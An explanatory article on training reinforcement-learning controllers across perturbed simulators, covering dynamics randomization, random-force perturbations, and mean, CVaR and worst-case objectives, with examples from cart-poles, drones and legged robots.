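# Training reinforcement-learning policies on perturbed copies of one simulator

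## The gap between a training simulator and the real world

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a score after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Training often takes millions of steps, and on a real machine every trial takes time, causes wear and risks breakage. Engineers therefore usually run the trials in a simulator, which computes what the machine would do, and then move the trained program to the machine.

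No simulator matches its machine exactly. The simulated friction may be slightly off, the real motor may respond late, or a part may weigh more than its listed weight, so a controller that works perfectly in simulation can fail on the hardware within seconds. One common remedy is to train on many perturbed versions of the simulator, in the hope that a controller that can handle all of them will also handle the real machine. Researchers make these versions by drawing new physical parameters for each training episode or by altering the transitions recorded in the simulator. Neither method needs data from any other environment.

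### A cart and a pole

The cart-pole is a standard test problem in control. A motor drives a cart along a short track, a pole turns on a hinge fixed to the cart, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a laboratory version in enough detail that we can use it to define the usual terms.

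The state, s, is everything needed to predict what happens next. Here it consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action, a, is the voltage sent to the motor, between −10 and +10 volts. The controller chooses it every hundredth of a second. The transition model, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. For the cart-pole it comes from the equations of motion, which contain the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the friction in the hinge and several properties of the motor. The reward, r, is 1 when the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre of the track and the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright, and 0 otherwise.

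The controller itself is the policy, written π: a rule, in this case a neural network, that takes in a state and puts out an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The expected return of policy π under transition model p is

J(π, p) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor, 0.99 here. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. With a reward of at most 1 per step, the return cannot exceed 100.

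Many algorithms train a second network beside the policy. This is the critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return the policy will collect after taking action a in state s. Nobody can look up the right answer for it, so the algorithm builds a stand-in from one observed step, the Bellman target:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state. Training pulls Q(s, a) towards this number. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic values the next state at 80; the target is then 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. Had the pole tipped further during that step, into a state worth only 70, the target would have been 70.3. With the reward computed from the current state and action, the physics enters the target only through s′. A method that changes s′ therefore changes, in effect, the physics the critic learns from.

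Cart-pole becomes a transfer problem when the pole changes between training and testing. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) trains policies with a pole of length 1.0 and tests them with lengths from 0.75 to 1.25. If the pole's mass stays the same, the angular acceleration that gravity gives a tilted pole is inversely proportional to its length, and so is the angular acceleration that a given voltage produces. Both are a third larger than in training at length 0.75 and a fifth smaller at 1.25.

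### Dynamics shift, and what it costs

A dynamics shift is a difference between the transition model in training and the one at deployment. For at least some states and actions,

p_train(s′ | s, a) ≠ p_real(s′ | s, a)

which is how Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it: the same state and the same action lead somewhere else. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, isolate the problem by assuming that simulator and reality share their states, actions, rewards and starting state, and differ in the transition model alone. The cart-pole with a longer pole fits that description exactly.

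*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists several causes of shift: physical effects that the simulator omits, wrongly estimated parameters, and the error from computing continuous motion in discrete steps. A wrong parameter, such as a pole length, is the easiest of these to fix because some simulator setting would correct it, whereas an omitted effect is a structural error that no setting removes. The real transition model may also change over time. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a four-legged research robot, reports that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet.

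The sim-to-real gap measures the cost of all this in return. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define it as the best return anyone could achieve in the real system minus the return the transferred policy earns there:

Gap(π) = max J(π′, p_real) − J(π, p_real)

with the maximum running over all policies π′. Da and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, follow them.

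The two definitions can give very different results. In an invented example, a policy scores 97 in the simulator and 82 on the real cart, where the best possible policy would score 90. Its gap is 8 by the first definition (90 − 82) and 15 by the second (97 − 82). A poor policy that scores 40 in both places has no gap by the second definition, although it scores 50 points below the best possible policy on the real cart. The second definition has the practical advantage that an engineer can measure the gap, whereas the first requires the best achievable return on a real machine, which nobody knows. But the first is better for judging whether a training method produces good policies, and "sim-to-real gap" has that meaning from here on.

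### Why a policy tuned to one simulator fails

Training in one fixed simulator rewards whatever works at that simulator's exact parameter values. If every pole has length 1.0, training doesn't penalize a policy whose corrections are timed correctly only for that length. On a shorter pole the same correction can come too late, and a longer pole responds to it more slowly than any pole did in training. Training also doesn't penalize a policy for leaving little margin for error. The policy can run the cart close to the edge of the permitted zone, or let the pole swing through a large angle, without losing reward, because it always recovers in the simulator.

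A policy can score lower in the real world than in its simulator even when the simulator's errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the real pole is equally likely to be short or long, and the engineer, guessing independently, is equally likely to give the simulator a short or long pole. Policy A scores 90 on short poles and 50 on long ones, policy B does the reverse, and policy C scores 75 on both. Training in a short-pole simulator selects A, and training in a long-pole simulator selects B. The selected policy scores 90 in its simulator but averages 70 on the real pole. Policy C would average 75, but neither simulator would select it.

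Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Write Ĵₙ(π) for the average return of a policy over n sampled transition models. The bias is

E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, p) ]

with both maxima over policies. It is the score one expects to see after optimizing on the sample, minus the best average score that any policy truly has. In the example n is 1 and the bias is 90 − 75 = 15. It is never negative, because picking the maximum of an uncertain estimate favours policies on which the estimate errs upwards. In expectation it falls as n grows, which is a first argument for training on more than one model. The argument assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples.

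A simulator often leaves out some of the real world's physics, and an optimizer can then do worse than overfit to a parameter value. It can find behaviour that earns reward only because of the omission. In *The Open Ant*, early policies earned high simulated rewards by jittering the robot's feet very fast, a motion the physical robot could not reproduce. Xu and Tran's first controller for swinging a cart-mounted pole up from below switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds. Their equations of motion did not include wheel slip, but the real cart's plastic wheels slipped and broke. They point out that maximizing a sum of rewards in discrete time tends to produce this switching between extremes, and that a shorter time step, which usually makes the simulation more accurate, allows faster switching.

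*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a robotic fish, states the general point: "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The paper offers this as an interpretation that its experiments do not prove, but it fits the other cases. The point also applies to simulators that a neural network has learned from recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines one that almost never predicts a fall because its training data contain none. A policy that would make a real robot fall looks fine in that simulator.

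A policy can still transfer successfully despite this gap. One that reacts to the measured angle a hundred times a second corrects many small errors, and Xu and Tran's balancing controller moved from a single accurate simulator to the hardware without trouble. For small shifts, an old result called the simulation lemma limits how much return the policy can lose. Wagenmaker and colleagues state it for undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. In their version, ε bounds the total variation distance between simulated and real transition probabilities (the largest difference in the probability of any event) at every state, action and step. The policy that is optimal in the simulator then loses at most 2H²ε of return in reality.

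The return cannot exceed H, so the lemma's bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H), or 1 in 4,000 for a 2,000-step episode. In a simulator without random noise, total variation distance also ignores how far apart two next states are. If a pole of 1.01 ends up very close to where a pole of 1.00 would have been, the two transition models still put all their probability on different states, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The bound is then uninformative, even though the policy might still work well.

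### What the engineer can get at

Methods for training on perturbed models differ in what they require of the training environment. On the cart-pole the possibilities look like this:

- Recorded transitions only. The engineer has records of the form (s, a, r, s′) from one environment at one setting, and can collect more with the current policy, but cannot change the environment. Every record comes from a pole of length 1.0. Any perturbation has to happen afterwards, by replacing s′ before computing the Bellman target.
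- A simulator with adjustable parameters. The engineer can set the length to 0.8, run an episode, set it to 1.1 and run another. This takes access to the simulator's settings, and enough knowledge of the system to choose sensible ranges.
- Several separately built environments. The engineer has, for instance, two cart-pole simulators written on different physics engines, the software that computes how bodies move and collide.

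"One training environment" has a strict and a loose sense. Queeney and Benosman use the strict sense, in which the data come from a single setting. Only recorded transitions then qualify, and a simulator with changing parameters counts as a range of environments. In the loose sense, an adjustable simulator also counts as one environment because every copy runs the same equations, solver and code, so one can speak of perturbed copies of one simulator. The training simulator is then the environment at its default settings, which papers also call the nominal environment, and a perturbed model is any transition model obtained by altering the training simulator's transition model.

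Separately built environments do not count as perturbed copies of one simulator. Muratore and colleagues note in their review that two physics engines can differ in their numerical solvers and in their models of friction and contact. Changing a parameter such as pole length within one engine changes none of these. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, adds that parameters fitted to a robot in one simulator may not carry over to another.

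The strict sense matters most when the training environment is real equipment. To vary the pole length on a laboratory cart, someone would have to build and fit a set of poles, and for a chemical plant or a patient there may be no equivalent. Queeney and Benosman point out that fast, accurate simulators are not always available, and that the other well-known route to robustness, an adversary that interferes with the controller's actions during training, can be dangerous on real hardware. Perturbing recorded transitions changes only the calculation of the Bellman target, so the critic can learn from a pole that falls faster than the real one did without affecting the real cart's motion. The policy still has to act on the equipment to gather its data, so the ordinary risks of trial and error remain.

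### Two distinctions

Much of the literature calls these methods "domain randomization", a term that also covers changes to a simulator's visuals. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. If a camera measures the angle of the pole, new lighting changes the image but not how the pole falls, whereas a longer pole falls differently even if the angle is measured perfectly. The subject here is dynamics randomization. The distinction is not always sharp. Da and colleagues classify a delay between command and motion as a mismatch in the actions, but if the state includes the most recent commands, the delay becomes part of the transition model.

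Transfer methods also differ in whether they train the policy on data from the place of deployment. In zero-shot transfer, the policy is deployed without any such training. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe this as an adaptation budget of zero, while noting that the training beforehand still requires resources. Fine-tuning, which has a nonzero adaptation budget, typically runs the policy on the real system with some deliberate randomness in its actions and uses the results to improve it.

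A transfer is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the system where it is put to work. The real system can still be measured beforehand, since measurements such as weighing a pole don't train the policy. Chen and colleagues describe calibration, adjusting the simulator until it resembles the physical setup, as the usual step before any randomization. The policy can also be trained on real equipment. For example, a policy trained on a real cart with a pole of length 1.0 makes a zero-shot transfer if it is then used on a pole of length 1.25 without further training.

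## Randomizing the physical parameters of a simulator

Dynamics randomization, in which the simulator repeatedly draws new physical parameters during training, is older than deep learning. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) cites a 1995 paper on evolving robot controllers in simulation as an early example. In 2017 a research team trained neural-network policies entirely in simulation to push an object with a robot arm. The policies performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation. They reliably moved the object to its target from random starting positions and tolerated significant calibration errors.

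OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes policies for a much harder machine, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported that a hand could solve the puzzle after training only in simulation, with an algorithm that automatically widened the parameter ranges. Valassakis and colleagues count the hand among the method's biggest successes but argue that such papers understate the engineering behind them.

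### The training loop

Dynamics randomization adds little to ordinary training:

1. Choose the parameters to vary. For a robot these usually include masses, friction, damping, motor strength and the delay between a command and the resulting motion.
2. Give each parameter a range around its default value.
3. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every parameter and load the values into the simulator.
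4. Run the episode with the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
5. Update the policy on the records from all the parameter sets together, then return to step 3.

*Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) describes a version of this loop for legged robots. At the start of each episode, the algorithm replaces the default robot model with a perturbed one and draws a delay and a motor-strength factor, which multiplies every torque the controller commands. To produce the delay, the controller reads the robot's state slightly before each time step ends, and the previous torque keeps acting until the step is over.

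The engineer also has to choose how to draw the values. Valassakis and colleagues draw most parameters uniformly from a range, but they draw multipliers on a logarithmic scale, which makes halving a friction coefficient as likely as doubling it. The ranges differ a good deal between projects, and the table shows some from three experiments. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) used a four-legged robot, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used a full-size humanoid, and *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) used a simulated drone.

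| Parameter | Xie and colleagues | Cha and colleagues | Haridevan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.8 to 1.2 × default | 0.6 to 1.4 × default | 0.9 to 1.1 × default |
| Inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 × default | 0.6 to 1.4 × default (motor armature only) | 0.9 to 1.1 × default |
| Motor response | position gain ± 20 Nm/rad | motor constant 0.8 to 1.2 × default | time constants 0.9 to 1.1 × default |
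| Delay | 0 to 20 ms | 0 to 10 ms | fixed |
| Ground friction | fixed | 0.6 to 1.4 × default | fixed |

Training runs many episodes in parallel, and each simulated robot can have its own parameters. Cha and colleagues simulate 4,096 robots at once and update the policy after every 98,304 time steps, or 24 per robot. After 5,000 updates, the policy has learned from about 490 million time steps, or roughly 45 days of simulated walking at 125 time steps per second. Randomization lengthens training because the policy has more to learn. *Generalizing from simulation*, an OpenAI article by Peng, Pinto and colleagues, reports that it slowed their training by a factor of three.

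### What the policy maximizes

Write ξ for one complete set of parameters, D for the distribution from which the simulator draws it, and p_ξ for the resulting transition model. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_ξ∼D [ J(π, p_ξ) ]

which is the expected return averaged over the parameter distribution. If D makes short and long poles equally likely, as in the earlier example, training selects policy C, because its average of 75 beats the 70 of the policies specialized for one length.

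Because the distribution D does not depend on the policy, the gradient of the average return with respect to the policy's parameters is the average of the gradients for the individual perturbed models. An unmodified standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can estimate this average by pooling data from all the simulated robots.

According to Valassakis and colleagues, the underlying hypothesis is that the real system falls within the distribution of simulated ones. If it falls outside that distribution, the objective guarantees nothing about the policy's performance. Even within the distribution, a policy can have a high average reward while failing on a few unusual parameter sets.

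### A draw per episode or noise at every step

A real machine's errors tend to persist. A cart that is 10% too heavy at the start of an episode is still 10% too heavy at the end, and drawing ξ once per episode reproduces this. Drawing new noise at every step produces errors that partly cancel. Suppose a wrong parameter changes a cart's velocity by a small amount e at every step and nothing corrects it. After 100 steps, the velocity is off by 100e. If the changes have the same size but random signs, the typical error is only 10e, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

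The two schemes also pose different mathematical problems. A simulator that redraws ξ at every step behaves like one environment with the transition model

p̄(s′ | s, a) = E_ξ∼D [ p_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

and training maximizes J(π, p̄). With one draw per episode, training maximizes the average of J(π, p_ξ) instead, and each episode has consistent physics. The early part of an episode then contains evidence about the rest of it, which a policy with memory can use.

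### A pendulum on a drone

Haridevan and colleagues used the robot simulator Gazebo to train two policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. One policy trained with fixed parameters. For the other, the simulator multiplied the mass, the inertia and the motors' time constants by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. These changes are modest. With 10% less mass, for example, the same thrust produces about 11% more acceleration. The simulator drew new factors every ten episodes rather than every episode, which doesn't change the average that training maximizes but does mean the policy trains on fewer different drones.

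The researchers then ran 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters. The policy trained with fixed parameters earned a mean reward of 439.89 (± 175.97), and the policy trained with randomization earned 642.97 (± 232.07), or 46% more. During training, the second policy had earned 398.45 (± 130.33), about 7% less than the first policy's 427.98 (± 138.62). Both policies scored higher in the test than in training, probably because training rewards include the results of exploratory actions, so training and test rewards are not directly comparable.

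If the spreads are standard deviations across episodes, the results of individual episodes overlap considerably, but a difference of 203 between two means over 1,000 episodes is far too large to be sampling noise. Retraining with another random seed could also shift the means. On a simpler hovering task in the same paper, the final return varied by about 7% between seeds, which is small next to 46%. The comparison took place entirely in the simulator. It shows that randomization protects a policy against the kinds of parameter changes it trained on, but a real drone may differ in other ways.

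Xu and Tran used randomization to fix the swing-up controller that had broken the wheels of a real cart and pole. They drew selected parameters uniformly from intervals around their default values and gradually widened the intervals during training. They also filtered rapid changes out of the motor voltage. The new policy, which had no training on the hardware, swung the real pole high enough for the balancing controller to take over in all their experiments. The improvement was only partly due to randomization, because the filter acted directly on the rapid switching that had broken the wheels.

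### Random forces in place of random parameters

Setting dozens of parameter ranges takes time, and simulators don't expose every parameter. An easier method is to apply random forces to the simulated machine and leave its parameters unchanged. This works because a wrong parameter has the same effect on motion as an additional force.

Suppose a cart has mass m in the simulator and m + Δm in reality. When the motor pushes with force F, the real cart's acceleration a satisfies (m + Δm)a = F. Moving one term to the other side gives

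m a = F − Δm a

The real cart moves exactly as the simulated cart would if a second force, −Δm a, also acted on it. With m = 1 kg, Δm = 0.1 kg and F = 2.2 newtons, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared and the second force is −0.2 newtons. Cha and colleagues carry out the same rearrangement for a whole robot. Errors in inertia, gravity, contact forces and motor behaviour all combine into one additional torque at each joint, which depends on the robot's state and on the parameters. (For a robot that is free to move around, the rearrangement also needs a force on its body.)

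An engineer can also perturb the control input. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can matter with a classic example from control theory, in which the controller receives noisy measurements of only one of two state variables. The optimal controller keeps the system stable only while the system's response to a command stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled response, so a motor 0.1% too strong would make it unstable. A simple reinforcement-learning method found a policy that performed 8.3% worse than the optimum, and its upper limit was only 1.0109. Adding random perturbations to the control input during training widened these margins. Larger perturbations make the policy more robust but reduce its performance.

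Valassakis and colleagues tested random forces on a real robot arm with seven joints. At every time step the simulator added a random force, drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a puck to a goal, or tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a goal. These are the success rates on the real arm for policies without memory:

| Training method | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
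|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |

All three policies trained with fixed parameters had succeeded in every simulated test. The reaching and pushing percentages each come from 21 real trials, but the sliding percentages each come from seven, so 14% is one success. The policy trained with random forces also dropped the puck in four of its seven sliding trials, while the one trained with randomized parameters didn't drop it in any trial but didn't reach the goal either.

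The researchers deliberately limited how much they tuned each method. Tuning parameter randomization still took several days, with 31 to 67 parameters to set depending on the task. Tuning random forces took a few hours, with 7 to 13 ranges to set. More tuning might have narrowed the difference in success rates, so they conclude only that random forces did no worse overall.

As explained above, a force that changes at every step imitates a lasting error poorly. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues, 2024) therefore also perturbs four-legged robots with a torque offset at each joint, drawn once per episode and then held constant. The joints behave roughly like springs that pull towards a commanded angle, so a constant torque shifts the angle at which a joint settles, much as a heavier load would. With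 the stiffness used on one robot, 15 newton-metres per radian, an offset of 1.5 newton-metres shifts a joint by about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees.

In the researchers' preferred version, half of the simulated robots receive random torques at every step and the other half receive constant offsets. The engineer sets only the maximum torque and the maximum offset. The researchers tested the policies in a second simulator, where a robot had to climb random stairs while its body mass varied from 22 to 65 kilograms, compared with 27 in training. The mixed method's success rate was on average 53% higher than that of torques redrawn at every step. Constant offsets alone did about as well as the mixture, suggesting that they account for most of the improvement. Both came close to a standard method that combines extensive parameter randomization with a learned model of the motors, and sometimes beat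 it. Two real robots, the ANYmal C and the Unitree A1, then walked using policies trained with the mixed method, including over uneven ground outdoors.

Where the forces act also matters. When Campanaro and colleagues pushed on the body of the simulated ANYmal with random forces above 5 newtons, the policy learned to hop on all four legs at once. Hopping made the robot hard to knock over but wasted energy, so they perturbed only the joints. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that random pushes made a two-legged robot's policies more robust in the real world, but that the size and timing of the pushes were hard to choose and complicated the training.

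Cha and colleagues extend this idea with a small neural network, which they fill with random weights at the start of each episode and never train. The network computes additional joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres from the robot's current motion. These torques depend on the state, as the effect of a wrong parameter does, but they can also take forms that no parameter setting would produce.

The researchers compared three methods on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms, with three separately trained policies for each. The real robot walked without falling under all three policies trained with the random network, two of the three trained with parameter randomization, and none of the three trained with the mixed method of Campanaro and colleagues. Three policies per method are too few to establish that the random network beats parameter randomization on hardware.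 The failure of the mixed method is more striking because it had looked better than parameter randomization in simulation. When the researchers added joint springs that were absent from training, the simulated robot kept walking under all three mixed-method policies but lost its balance under all three parameter-randomization policies.

### When a policy transfers without randomization

Xie and colleagues question whether four-legged robots need dynamics randomization. They trained policies with fixed parameters for the Laikago, and the policies walked on the real robot without further training. In simulation, a policy for trotting, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, stayed upright with up to about 9 kilograms added to the robot's body or with a delay of up to 17 milliseconds. On the real robot, the limits were 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for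 the body's mass is typically accurate to within 5%, and the robot's own delay is usually below 4 milliseconds. Training with fixed parameters thus produced more tolerance than the real errors required, which helps explain why the policies worked on the robot. However, the real robot sometimes tolerated less than the simulated one. In pacing, where the two legs on one side move together, the limit on added load fell from 20 kilograms in simulation to 8 on the robot.

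Earlier work on the same robot had found that such policies needed adaptation on the hardware, even with randomization. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to giving their policies an estimate of the body's velocity and using motors that pull only softly towards the commanded joint angles. When they removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. When they made the motors four times stiffer, the trotting robot moved rigidly and kicked its feet backwards. Both versions failed on the real robot, even with randomization over the ranges in the first table.

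Randomization also made the policies worse in some respects. In policies without the velocity estimate, it raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the tolerated load fell from 18 to 9 kilograms and the tolerated sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons. Those policies already had a design flaw, so the comparisons don't show that randomization would make a well-designed policy less robust. With the normal design, the reported drawback was that the trotting robot's top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the hardware.

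Randomizing only the delay gave a better result. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with delays between 0 and 20 milliseconds and kept everything else fixed. It tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds, compared with 17 for the policy trained without randomization, again both in simulation and on the real robot.

*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) reports that a different four-legged robot moved shakily in the real world when its controller had been trained without randomization. The paper attributes this to small differences between the real and simulated robots in leg length, motor position and centre of mass. Xie and colleagues themselves expect the need for randomization to vary with the robot and the motion, and to be greater for running and jumping. They recommend using simulation to find the parameters a policy is most sensitive to, then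 randomizing only those.

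## Optimizing for the average, the bad cases or the worst case

A policy with a high average return over the perturbed models can still fail on a few of them. An engineer who cannot accept those failures has to change the training objective, which sets how much each model counts.

### Three objectives and one example

Suppose a policy earns returns of 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 on five equally likely perturbed models. The usual objective, the mean E_ξ∼D [ J(π, p_ξ) ], is 35/5 = 7.

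A tail measure looks mainly at the bad cases. The most common one is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction ε of models:

CVaR_ε(π) = E_ξ∼D [ J(π, p_ξ) | J(π, p_ξ) ≤ q_ε ]

where q_ε is the return that the policy fails to exceed on a fraction ε of the models. With ε = 0.4, only the worst two models count, and the result is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

The third objective is the minimum over an uncertainty set 𝒫, the set of transition models that the policy has to withstand:

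Worst(π) = min over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p)

In the example it is 2. Computing the minimum requires no probabilities, only a decision about which models belong in the set. CVaR equals the mean when ε = 1 and approaches the minimum as ε approaches 0.

CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off. If the best return in the example rose from 10 to 20, the average of the worst two would still be 4. The Wang transform is a smoother tail measure that gives every model some weight but gives bad ones more. (Queeney and Benosman's method, which applies risk measures to altered recorded transitions, can use it.) Sort the n returns from worst to best. The weight of the i-th is

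w_i = Φ(Φ⁻¹(i/n) + η) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((i − 1)/n) + η)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and η sets the degree of caution. With η = 0.75 the calculation runs as follows:

| Return | Share of models up to here | Φ⁻¹ of the share | After adding 0.75 | Φ of the result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.84 | −0.09 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
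| 6 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.59 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | ∞ | ∞ | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Each weight is the increase in the fifth column from one row to the next. The weighted sum is 0.46 × 2 + 0.23 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.06 × 10, or about 5.0. Setting η to 0 gives every model a weight of 0.2, which makes the weighted sum equal the mean, while a very large η puts all the weight on the worst model.

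The choice matters when policies trade good cases against bad ones. Here are the original policy and two invented rivals:

| Policy | Returns, worst first | Mean | Worst two | Wang, η = 0.75 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Careful | 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Uniform | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The original policy has the highest mean return, the careful policy scores best on both tail measures, and the uniform policy has the highest minimum. Compared with the careful policy, the uniform policy's average return is 1.8 points lower and its worst-case return is one point higher.

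### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory of worst-case optimization predates its use with neural networks. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard treatments in 2005. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition model and rewards. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest minimum return over that set.

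One way to build the set is to start from estimated transition probabilities and allow each to be off by a limited amount. Suppose that after some action the pole falls with an estimated probability of 0.1, and that the true probability may differ by up to 0.05. A fallen pole is worth 0 and an upright one 80. The expected value of the next state is 0.9 × 80 = 72 by the estimate, but 0.85 × 80 = 68 in the worst case. The robust Bellman equation builds this pessimism into every step:

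V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E_s′∼p [ V(s′) ] ]

V(s) is the best worst-case return from state s, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions the engineer allows for state s and action a. Robust value iteration starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to all states. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) recount in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps cut the error to a hundredth of its initial size.

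The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the transition model may vary independently at every state and action. An imaginary opponent can then choose the worst next-state distribution for each state and action without restricting its choices elsewhere, so one large minimization splits into many small ones. With three pole lengths and 1,000 combinations of state and action, the rectangular set contains 3¹⁰⁰⁰ transition models, since every combination may use any of the three lengths, yet a sweep needs only 3,000 one-step averages. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Successor Features* that without some such structure the problem is computationally intractable in general.

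But a real pole doesn't change length during an episode, which is the source of the over-caution. Suppose an episode passes through two states, and in each the controller can correct quickly or slowly. A quick correction loses 10 points in the first state if the pole is short, and 10 in the second if the pole is long. Otherwise it loses nothing. A slow correction always loses 7.

Correcting quickly both times loses exactly 10 points on either pole, and correcting slowly both times loses 14, so the quick policy is better. But the robust Bellman equation takes the worst case in each state separately. In each state, a quick correction loses 10 points at worst and a slow one always loses 7, so solving the equation gives the slow correction twice. This avoids a loss of 20 points that could occur only if the pole were short in the first state and long in the second.

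The same example shows that the problem is hard without rectangularity because the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in the other. If the controller corrects slowly in the second state, a slow correction is also better in the first, since a quick one could bring the total cost to 17. If it corrects quickly in the second state, a quick correction is better in the first as well.

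Rectangularity therefore makes an already pessimistic objective more pessimistic. Even when the pole keeps one length per episode, a single model in the set can determine the minimum, however unlikely that model is. Nikulski and colleagues call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as hostile to the agent.

### Training on the worst fraction of episodes

Deep-learning methods rarely solve these problems exactly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, approximate the CVaR objective with a small change to the randomization loop:

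1. Draw 240 parameter sets and run one episode with each.
2. Sort the episodes by return and find the cut-off for the worst fraction ε.
3. Discard every episode above the cut-off. With ε = 0.1, 24 remain.
4. Update the policy on the remaining episodes only, then return to step 1.

The method selects individual episodes rather than models, so an episode on an easy model can land in the worst tenth because of an unlucky starting position. Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable. Policy-gradient methods make the actions in high-return episodes more likely, and an untrained policy has few such episodes to learn from if it trains only on its worst ones. The researchers therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 rounds and switched to the chosen ε for the last 100.

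They tested the method on a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia all varied, with the mass between 3 and 9 around a default of 6. The table gives the returns over a grid of test parameters:

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
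| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth (ε = 0.2) | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on all episodes fell in more than a quarter of the tests, while the one trained on the worst tenth of episodes fell in fewer than a tenth and had a 5% lower mean return. Most of the improvement in the mean came from randomizing the simulator, which nearly doubled it.

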